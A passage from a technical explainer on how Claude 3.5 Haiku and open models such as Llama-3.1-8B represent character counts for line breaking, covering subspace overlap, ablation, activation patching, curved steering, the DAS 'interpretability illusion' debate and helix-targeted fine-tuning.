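For random subspaces, the expected overlap is the dimension of the larger one divided by the dimension of the full space. Two random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.017, so an overlap this small would not show that a model had learned to separate two quantities.

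Yan and colleagues raise this objection and compare their result with random subspaces. During training, the subspace for new tasks starts inside the task plane and ends up overlapping it about as much as a random subspace would. Training therefore removed an existing overlap but did not make the subspaces more perpendicular than random ones.

d is also uncertain, because a model's states may vary mostly in a small part of the residual stream. If two quantities both lay in the same six dimensions, a cosine of 0.016 would be a real finding, since 0.41 would be unremarkable. Shai and colleagues use untrained networks as their baseline, which avoids the need to choose d. The subspaces already overlapped substantially in those networks, so random directions alone would have been a misleading comparison.

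Gurnee and colleagues report no cosine, angle or overlap between the subspaces for the room left and the next word's length. They call the subspaces near-orthogonal in the introduction and orthogonal later, based on a plot of principal components. Such a plot can rule out a small angle between the main directions, but 80 degrees and 90 look almost the same in it.

Among 22,500 pairs of probes for character count and line width, the highest cosine is about 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. If the residual stream had 4,096 dimensions, this cosine would be 16 times the typical value for random directions, and the highest of 22,500 random pairs would be only about 0.06. Count and width are therefore related well beyond chance, even though the angle looks wide. Room and length could have a similar relation that the plot does not show.

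Comparing the overlap between the two subspaces at several depths with that of random subspaces of matching variance would help to decide between the explanations. Overlap at chance level would need no special cause, since unrelated parts of the network could produce it by writing into unrelated directions. A negative cosine between the axes for more room and for longer words could mean that the model had moved towards the opposed arrangement that is best for a single comparison, or that both sets of averages already contained part of the finished decision.

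## How do interventions test whether the model uses these quantities?

Probes, averages and principal components show that the states of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain a character count, the room left on the line and the length of the next word, but they don't show that the model uses these quantities. To test whether it does, researchers change the state while the model runs and check whether the newline appears or disappears where they predicted.

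### Removing a subspace

The simplest intervention is ablation. If the columns of a matrix P are k perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, then PPᵀh is the part of the state h inside it, and

h′ = h − PPᵀh

sets that part to zero and leaves the rest alone. Gurnee and colleagues did this at a single early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the top k principal components of the average states for the 150 counts. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

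The random control is weak. On average, a random six-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains only 0.15% of a state's squared length, so removing it should hardly affect any prediction. A stronger control would remove a subspace that holds as much variance as the count but encodes something else.

The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more informative, although part of it is arithmetic. Suppose that one token in 15 is a newline, and that a model without a count assigns a newline a probability of 1/15 everywhere. Compared with a model that predicts with certainty whether each token is a newline, its loss is higher by ln 15, or 2.7, on newlines and by only 0.07 on other tokens. Damaging only the count will therefore always raise the loss more on newlines. But the result does show that the subspace does not carry much of the information required to predict ordinary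 words. It could have, because unrelated features can share directions. Gurnee and colleagues consider such overlap less of a risk here because the count subspace is active at most tokens.

Ablation also leaves the state at a point that matches no count, since the count curve does not pass through the origin. Ablation shows that the subspace matters for line breaks, but not that the model uses the count represented there. To show that, we have to substitute a different count and check whether the model's line-break predictions change to match it.

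### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes running the model on a source prompt, storing one component's activation, then running the model on a base prompt with the stored activation substituted. If the output moves towards that of the source prompt, the component matters for the difference between the two outputs.

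Copying a complete state can prove very little. If we copied the state at "called" from the tin prompt into the aluminum prompt after the last layer, the model would predict "tin" however it had reached that decision. We learn more by copying only the part inside a subspace:

h′ = h(base) + PPᵀ(h(source) − h(base))

Both prompts have 8 characters remaining, so copying the subspace for characters remaining should change nothing. Copying the subspace for the next word's length should remove the newline, because it replaces a length of 9 with a length of 4, which fits.

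Path patching, which Makelov and colleagues credit to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tests a single connection. Suppose component A adds a vector a to the residual stream x, and a later component B reads x. In path patching, B alone receives

x − a(base) + a(source)

while every other component still receives x. In linebreaking, we could change the line width that one boundary head reads at a newline and leave the other heads alone. If the model's estimate of the room left depends on that head, the newline's probability should change even though the rest of the network still has the correct width.

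### Substituting another count

Gurnee and colleagues used a method that needs no second prompt. They took the average state μ(c) over all tokens with character count c, and computed

new state = original state − μ(true count) + μ(chosen count)

To make the model treat the count of 42 in the aluminum prompt as 30, we subtract μ(42) and add μ(30). This preserves everything that distinguishes the token from the average token with a count of 42.

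The researchers tried a range of counts, substituting each one at three adjacent early layers, probably because a later head could otherwise recompute the original count from the token lengths. They also changed the last two tokens together, giving "also" a count six lower than "called" to keep the two consistent. (The true gap is seven, counting the space, but being off by one is minor compared with the probes' typical error of five characters.) In one version they substituted the complete average vectors, and in the other only the part inside the six-dimensional count subspace. Changing those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model breaks the line.

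They repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining. Ablating it again had a large effect only before newlines, and substituting a different value at the last token changed the probability of a newline. The full stop matters in this example because "aluminum." needs ten characters, counting the full stop and the space before the word.

| Chosen count (width 50) | Equivalent characters remaining | "aluminum" fits (9) | "aluminum." fits (10) |
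|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 12 | yes | yes |
| 40 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 41 | 9 | yes | no |
| 42 | 8 | no | no |

Lowering the count by two early in the model should therefore have the same effect as raising the characters remaining by two later on. Both interventions work, which fits the proposed order: the count determines the characters remaining, and the characters remaining determine the decision. Combining the interventions would test this order. If the count affects the decision only through the characters remaining, the model should still predict a newline when we substitute a count of 30 in the early layers but hold the characters remaining at 8 afterwards.

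The averages confound character count with line width. The test texts had widths from 15 to 150, so a count of 42 occurs on lines of many widths, but a count of 140 occurs only on lines of 140 characters or more. Substituting μ(140) could therefore also change the line width represented in the state. The six-dimensional version has the same problem because its subspace comes from the same averages. This hardly matters between 40 and 42, where the mix of widths is almost identical. For larger changes, averaging only over lines wide enough to contain every count in the test would be safer.

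### Steering along a line or a curve

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the state. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) writes the classical form as h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction v is often the difference between two averages, such as μ(60) − μ(20).

If the averages lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve. On a circle where each character corresponds to 6 degrees, counts 20 apart are separated by 120 degrees, so their midpoint is half a radius from the centre. For counts 30 apart, the midpoint is the centre, which is equally far from every count. For counts two apart, the midpoint is less than 1% of the radius away from the circle, so small steps stay close to the curve.

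*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies models that generate images from text, gives a formula for steering along a curve γ:

x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

where z is the current state's position on the curve. If the curve is a straight line with direction w, the added vector is αw and the formula reduces to ordinary steering. If we use the averages μ(c) as the curve and the known count as z, we get the substitution formula of Gurnee and colleagues. Their intervention therefore already follows the count curve, and does not cut across it even when the chosen count is far from 42.

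*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the model's average state for each answer, then moved the state from one average to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the predicted day changed in order from Monday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between days that are not neighbours.

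They also fitted a curve to the model's normal output probabilities and added up how far the outputs were from it along each path. In a second experiment, they chose a path through the normal outputs and searched for states that would produce it. They used R-squared to measure how closely those states followed the activation curve, with the straight path as a baseline.

| Task | Output deviation, straight path | Output deviation, curved path | R² of states found from outputs | R² of straight path |
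|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path's advantage in the first experiment is partly a result of how the path was constructed. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, which we would expect to produce normal outputs. The backward search is better evidence because it did not require the states to stay near the curve. The states it found for ages stayed only moderately close to the curve.

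*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure of straight steering on a model whose predictions approximate a bell curve. Moving the state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 made the predictions much too spread out at 500, while following the curve formed by the model's states kept the predictions' shape. In synthetic data with adjustable curvature, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that its nonlinear method outperformed straight steering when the curvature was high. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trained a network to choose the path, and the paths it learned had a pronounced bend.

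### Learning which subspace to swap

Gurnee and colleagues chose their subspaces from averages. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a subspace by trying out interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the procedure formally. For linebreaking it would work as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm with a named intermediate variable, such as "room = width − count; break if the next word is longer than the room".
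2. Take a base prompt and a source prompt, and work out what the algorithm would output for the base if its room came from the source. With the aluminum prompt as base and a source with 20 characters remaining, the answer is "aluminum".
3. Run the model on the base, swapping in the source's values inside a trial subspace.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to minimise −log p(answer from step 2), summed over many pairs.
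5. On new pairs, count how often the model gives the algorithm's answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The method can find directions that no one would have guessed, but step 4 selects them for their effect on the output, which can mislead. Makelov and colleagues showed this using a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second, which they call dormant, is connected to the output but is always zero. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

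Copying the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit. It leaves the third unit unchanged, so it only appears to have found where the network stores its input.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers copied in activations from versions with the first two names swapped, to try to make the model answer "John". They measured how much the logit difference between the names fell, where 100% means that the model no longer preferred "Mary".

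| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation of one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction learned by DAS in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction learned by DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

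In the MLP layer, patching along the learned direction worked, although copying the whole activation did not. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. In the residual stream, the effect survived removal of the disconnected part, which there means the part invisible to the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because all contributions from earlier layers at a token pass through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position.

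### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects the correct direction. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the unit that carries the signal, but it too has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

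This number depends on leaving the remainder at its length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output becomes 5 again. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction does better, with an output of 2.6. So Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part cannot identify the correct direction in this network, though not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the directions.

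The dispute over GPT-2 is about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, given that the model completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components often share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the top prediction. I find these positions compatible. The learned direction affects the output, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

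*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general check that compares the effect of a learned part with that of the whole state. It proves that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first approximation. In the toy network, changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. The directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) contribute +4, −4 and +4. The first two normally cancel, but they don't when a patch copies only one of them.

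Replacing part of the model's state can have a larger effect than replacing all of it when the rest has the opposite effect, and training for a large effect tends to find such parts. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state, rather than to maximize its own effect, removed most of the excess.

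These problems affect the linebreaking interventions much less. The interventions act on the residual stream, and their subspaces come from principal components, which aren't trained to change the output. In the toy network, the first principal component is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and a patch along it gives (5, 0, 5), the state that the network computes for an input of 5. Gurnee and colleagues also substituted complete average vectors, which provides a reference for the six-dimensional version.

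### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS normally looks for a linear subspace. Because models store many quantities on curves, one could let DAS learn a nonlinear change of coordinates first. Sutter and colleagues prove that if this map is unrestricted, DAS can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all information about the input and that, for any desired output, each layer has a state that produces it.

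In practice the maps don't have to be very unusual. Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the map and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with the two names in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

The theorem only proves that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples, so testing on new prompts from the same task is not a sufficient safeguard.

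This objection does not apply to the substitution of counts. The count curve is nonlinear, but the averages determine its position before any intervention, and the six-dimensional subspace around it is linear. The objection would apply to a study that trained a flexible map until swapping "characters remaining" produced the right line breaks. Such a study should at least show that the same procedure fails on a model with random weights.

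### Changing the text instead of the state

Any edit to an internal state can produce a state that never occurs naturally. An average over thousands of tokens may not resemble the state of any one token, and setting the count to 10 in the middle of a long line conflicts with what other heads can still read from the earlier tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues in which such interventions activated hidden pathways.

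Changing the text avoids this problem, because the model then computes every state itself. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the heads involved in counting do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the string "@@" instead. This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, and it can make sense to start counting there.

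The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to "@@" as well as the earlier newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

To check whether any unusual string would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. The newline had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion and usually remained the top prediction afterwards. Half of the strings repeated a single character, and these were no more disruptive than the mixed ones. The few strings that substantially lowered the newline's probability, such as ">>", "}};" and "||", mostly looked like code or delimiters. (The paper includes "}};" although it has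 three characters.) Strings that lowered the probability more also tended to distract the counting heads more.

The string "@@" also affected the model's answers when it had to pick the shorter of two pieces of text, regardless of the order of the options. This suggests that the string disturbs an estimate of length, not just the tendency to produce newlines.

The correlation with attention doesn't rule out another explanation. Delimiters make a text look like code, which often isn't wrapped at a fixed width. This resemblance to code could by itself make a newline less likely, and it could also change where the heads attend. We could separate the two explanations by leaving "@@" in the prompt and restoring the heads' original attention weights. If distraction is the cause, the newline's probability should recover.

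A second test is to move the string further along the line. A head that starts counting at "@@" should miss the characters before it, so the error should increase. Underestimating the current count makes the model overestimate the room left on the current line, while underestimating the width of an earlier line makes it underestimate that room.

### A test of the final hyperplane

None of these experiments changes the room left and the next word's length at the same time, and Gurnee and colleagues report no intervention on the joint geometry of the two quantities. The only evidence for the final hyperplane is how well it classifies averages and real tokens.

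A direct test would apply the substitution formula to both quantities. With u(i) and v(j) again standing for the averages for room i and length j, the new state is

h′ = h − u(i) + u(i′) − v(j) + v(j′)

If the model compares the room with the length, raising both by the same amount should leave its choice unchanged. Raising only the room should stop it from choosing a newline on the aluminum prompt, and raising only the length should make it choose one on the tin prompt.

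| Prompt | New room i′ | New length j′ | i′ − j′ | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum, unchanged | 8 | 9 | −1 | newline |
| Aluminum, more room | 12 | 9 | 3 | word |
| Aluminum, both raised by 4 | 12 | 13 | −1 | newline |
| Tin, unchanged | 8 | 4 | 4 | word |
| Tin, longer word | 8 | 10 | −2 | newline |
| Tin, both raised by 6 | 14 | 10 | 4 | word |

The third case is close enough that a small mismatch between the two scales could flip it. The experiment should therefore include many prompts with wider margins and, as a control, random changes of the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues have already moved two coordinates separately. They gave a language model random walks on a five-by-five grid of words, and steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that direction but barely changed it in the other.

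An intervention at 90% of the model's depth could produce the predicted pattern even if earlier layers had already compared the room and the length. If the state at that depth contained only the finished decision, both sets of averages would lie along the decision vector d, as in the earlier example with 225 combinations. Raising the room by 4 would then subtract 4d/15 from the state, and raising the length by 4 would add 4d/15. Either change alone would push the decision in the expected direction, and the two together would cancel.

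It would be better to substitute the length just before the break predictors become active and record whether they switch on and off as the table predicts. At that depth, the state still contains the planned word "aluminum", even if we give it the length of "tin". If changing the length has no effect but replacing the planned word does, the break predictors must get the length from the word's identity, and the decision would not be using the separate length curve.

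## Do open models build the same circuit?

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers can look for the linebreaking circuit only in open models. They have found the count curve in several of them and shown that line breaks depend on it in Llama-3.1-8B. They have also found a mechanism closely resembling the boundary heads in a larger Llama model, but on different tasks. Nobody seems to have looked in an open model for the final geometry, in which the room left on the line and the next word's length vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

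### Which open models can wrap text?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and recorded how often each model's top prediction was a newline where a line should end. Some tokenizers merge a newline with the spaces around it, so any token containing a newline counted. T-Tech then fitted linear probes for the character count at every layer and computed the principal components of the average states.

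| Model | Newlines predicted | Best probe layer | R² at that layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (across sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (across sizes) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
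| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Pythia-410m reached 63.8%, while GPT-2-XL, with more than three times as many parameters, reached only 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that the differences come from the training data. This is plausible because Pythia's training text includes source code, emails and court opinions, while GPT-2's came from web pages. But the two families also differ in architecture, so isolating the effect of the data would require training the same architecture on both collections.

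These accuracies cover only the places where a newline belongs, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%. Todd and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B predicted its first newline too early in 33.9% of cases. GPT-2 might do better at a width of 80, since 150 is about twice the width of most hard-wrapped text.

### How similar is the count curve?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe for the count reached an R-squared of 0.985 after layer 1. None of the seven open models came close, and in each of them the probe did best somewhere after the first two layers. If the counts were spread evenly from 0 to 149, the R-squared of 0.791 for Llama-3.1-8B would mean a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with about 5 for Claude.

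Some of the difference in layers may come from the test text. At a single width of 150, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a linear probe for one is also a linear probe for the other. Gurnee and colleagues used many widths, which separates the two quantities. A probe that peaks in a later layer of the open models could be detecting a comparison between count and width that the model has already made.

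T-Tech describes its probes as correlational, and in its results, better probe scores don't always accompany better task performance. The probe works slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicts far more of the newlines. Gemma-3-4B has a poor probe score, but its model family does well on the task.

The curve itself is a better match. In the six models other than GPT-2, three principal components account for 94% to 98% of the variance between the averages, while Claude needed six to reach 95%. The earlier argument about ringing implies that a curve with fewer dimensions distinguishes nearby counts less sharply, which is consistent with the weaker probes.

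T-Tech also found dictionary features that are each active over a limited range of counts. One in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. When T-Tech projected the average states onto the space spanned by these features, the curves in Llama and Gemma-2 hardly changed. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often left out their role in tracking position.

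The averages rotate in the plane of the first two components as the count grows. T-Tech fitted a straight line to the angle and obtained periods of 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Three separately trained models are unlikely to share such an odd number by chance, so the period probably comes from the 150-character lines. The leading components of a smooth open curve tend to be slow waves that fit the range of the data. T-Tech also notes the match with the line width. It reports that the curve turns clockwise in some models and counterclockwise in others, but this difference isn't meaningful, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one reverses the direction.

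### Removing the curve from Llama

Todd and colleagues found nearly the same curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe was also at layer 5, with an R-squared of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. Three components explained 96.8% of the variance.

They then removed those three components at layer 5. On lines of 150 characters, the average linebreaking error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. The damage grew with line width, and removing three random directions had no effect. Replacing the components with their averages had much the same effect as setting them to zero, so the damage doesn't come merely from moving the state to an unusual place. This is the best evidence that an open model uses the count curve to break lines. The researchers don't report substituting one count for another, the test that Gurnee and colleagues ran in Claude.

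The researchers also removed a different three-dimensional subspace, spanned by probes for the count. One probe predicts the count itself, and the other two predict its cosine and sine with a period of 155. Removing this subspace had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, but the error grew on wider lines.

A small example shows how removing a subspace can have little effect even when a probe can read the count from it accurately. Suppose the state has two coordinates, (c + e, e), where c is the count and e is unrelated variation that averages zero. The average states for different counts differ only in the first coordinate. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives exactly c. Removing the probe's direction leaves (c/2 + e, c/2 + e), from which a later layer can still estimate the count. Removing the first coordinate instead leaves (0, e), which contains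 no information about the count.

### Training Llama toward an ideal helix

The main experiment of Todd and colleagues asks whether a model breaks lines better if training makes its count curve more regular. They froze Llama-3.1-8B and added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a set of small trainable matrices, to the attention and MLP weights of layers 0 to 5. The training loss contained nothing about the model's predictions. It depended only on where the layer 5 states lay in the coordinates of the three probes:

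loss = L_mean + λ · L_spread

L_mean = average over all counts v of |m(v) − g(v)|² / r₀²

L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here m(v) is the average position of the tokens with count v, and g(v) is the target position. The first term pulls each average toward its target. The constant r₀² is the variance of the original model's averages around their centre. In the second term, σ is the typical distance of tokens from the average for their count, and σ₀ is its value in the original model. The researchers set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, so the second term pushes σ toward half of σ₀. Training begins with σ equal to σ₀, so the second term starts at 0.25.

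The targets lie on the helix

(cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

after a rotation or reflection to match the original curve and a rescaling that makes it somewhat larger. Training does require the true character count of every token, so the method still uses labels, though not for the output.

For comparison, the researchers trained an adapter of the same size in the same layers on ordinary next-token prediction. They trained both adapters on widths of up to 150 characters and tested them on widths of up to 300. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

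| Model | Mean linebreaking error | Helix fit (R²), counts 20–150 | Helix fit (R²), counts 20–300 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Trained toward the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 64.9% | 52.5% |

Training on the helix alone removed almost half of the error. Ordinary fine-tuning did better, mainly when the input contained only a few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, the two methods' errors were within about 0.4 characters of each other. Helix training also lowered scores on both general tests by almost three points.

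Ordinary fine-tuning, though, gave the lowest error while barely changing the fit to the helix, so a sharper helix does not by itself mean better line breaks.

The results on wide lines support the same conclusion. Both adapters helped most on wide lines with few earlier examples, including lines of widths that were absent from training. But beyond 150 characters the states no longer follow the helix, because the curve doesn't make a second turn in the three supervised dimensions. The improvement on those lines therefore can't have come from a clean helix at the larger counts. The missing second turn also supports the suspicion that the period of 155 is a property of the test text.

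### Does the helix shape matter?

Todd and colleagues repeated the training with other targets.

| Training target at layer 5 | Mean linebreaking error |
|---|---|
| Ideal helix in the probe coordinates | 7.3 |
| True count, read by a single linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle only, without the third coordinate | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Original averages in the probe coordinates, moved further apart | 9.0 |
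| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training the count to be readable along one direction gives 90% of the helix's improvement, so most of the benefit comes from supervising the right quantity. The helix adds the remaining 0.6 characters. The helix gives 47% of the improvement even in random directions, perhaps because training writes another copy of the count into those directions or improves the count elsewhere along the way.

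The last row is the most surprising, since removing the top three principal components badly damaged linebreaking. Later layers may depend on the exact shape of the curve in this subspace, which would make a tidier helix harder for them to use. The original averages were a better target here, with an error of 9.6 characters, which fell to 7.8 when the researchers spread the averages much further apart.

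### Why patching does not recover the gain

Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates at layer 5 from the trained model into the original one. This should have transferred the whole improvement if the coordinates carried all of it, but the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying the same coordinates from the model with ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the error to 12.9.

They then copied the directions in which the states of the original and helix-trained models differed most. At layer 5, copying 16 directions made the error worse (16.1 characters), 64 made no real difference (13.6), and 1,024 reduced it to 9.3. Copying the complete 4,096-dimensional state necessarily gave the full improvement, because the adapter changes nothing after layer 5. Between layers 14 and 20, 64 directions were enough to reduce the error to about 9.3. The improvement is spread over many directions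 at layer 5 and concentrated in fewer at these later layers, where the states are also closer to the finished decision.

The same thing happened in a second task, with questions such as which month comes four months after June. Feucht and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had found that Llama-3.1-8B treats this as ordinary addition, 6 + 4 = 10, and uses waves with decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The original model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96.

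Todd and colleagues trained an adapter on sums up to 24, using a loss that placed the starting month and the number of months to add on ideal circles at layer 18, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. With the best settings for each method, accuracy rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers chose the settings on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%. The shape mattered more here than in linebreaking, since evenly spaced points on a line gave only 60.5%. Circles in random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%.

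| What the researchers copied into the original model at layer 18 | Accuracy on months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| Coordinates in the supervised circles | 37.3% |
| 16 random directions | 36.5% |
| 16 directions that differ most | 68.9% |
| Same 16 directions, averaged over prompts with the same sum | 60.5% |
| Same 16 directions, averaged over prompts with the same number of months to add | 22.2% |

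The fifth row shows that most of the gain lies in a cleaner representation of the sum. The loss supervised only the two numbers to be added, but the trained model formed this representation in directions outside the supervised circles, so copying the circles does not transfer it.

For linebreaking, this weakens the inference that a subspace carries the computation if a probe can read the count from it. Applying a training signal to the probe coordinates was useful, but removing them hardly affected lines of ordinary width, and improving them hardly helped. The evidence is stronger for the principal components, at least as a necessary part of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues based their interventions in Claude on average states and their principal components, so the failed patch isn't direct evidence against their result.

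A subspace can also control a decision without being the main source of error. If the count is nearly right but the model's estimate of the line width is 13 characters too low, making the count exact would leave most of the error. Substituting chosen counts in Llama would directly test whether the subspace controls the decision.

### Are there boundary heads in open models?

Neither T-Tech nor Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that compare the count with the width. The closest match is the group of three heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two of that paper's three authors also worked on the Claude paper, so their result is not an independent replication.

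They found the heads by prompting the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, for example a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They copied activations from a prompt with a smaller number into the token after the number, then checked whether the model became more likely to finish early. It did when they copied into layers from about 4 to 18, but hardly at all when they copied into later layers. Heads in layer 18 must therefore read the length from this token. Only three heads in that layer had any noticeable output from the token, and their combined output was largest just before the target length.

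The geometry is very similar to Claude's. The researchers used random strings of 5 to 49 characters and compared three heads' keys, which reflect the length of an earlier string, with their queries, which reflect the position in the current one. The keys and queries both lay on curves, and their similarities showed ringing. For two heads, the best match was where position and length were about equal. The third matched early positions with longer lengths, much as a boundary head with an offset does.

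The heads also work across units. Keys for lengths measured in words, random characters or DNA bases matched one another when the lengths were in a nearly constant ratio, with an R-squared of 0.93 to 0.97. When Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the layer's output resembled the end of a countdown, they found the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes and padded table cells. Padding table cells is similar to linebreaking, because the model has to infer the cells' width from earlier rows.

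The causal experiments establish where the model stores the target length and when it reads that length. The match between the curves is only an observation, and the researchers report no ablation of the three heads. Removing them while the model continues wrapped text would show whether they serve as its boundary heads.

Bassi and Tomar searched for a similar operation in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, using tasks such as Python indentation. Their twist score for an attention head is one minus the correlation between the distances among the average states before the head's query matrix is applied and the same distances afterward. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The Qwen heads with the highest scores kept the indentation levels roughly in order.

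However, this score can't identify a boundary head. In the simplest account, a boundary head rotates one curve onto another, and a pure rotation would score zero because it leaves all distances unchanged. A better test would compare the queries for one quantity with the keys for the other, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. Bassi and Tomar's patches also measure only how much worse a probe becomes, not whether the model's own predictions would change.

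### The untested last step

Researchers could look for the final geometry by computing the same late-layer averages in Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the angle between the two sets. Gemma-2-9B might be a better choice, because it predicts newlines more reliably than the other models in T-Tech's table.

A result on a different task suggests that representing two quantities at right angles would not be enough for a model to use them reliably in its answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave six open models sequences in which one item was repeated, and varied the item's count separately from the sequence's length. The linear readouts for the two quantities had absolute cosines between 0.01 and 0.42, or angles from about 65 degrees to nearly 90. Yet when the models had to give the count immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time. In four of the six, a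 readout fitted to the internal states came within one of the true count more often than the model's own answer did.

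## How do models decide which of two numbers is larger?

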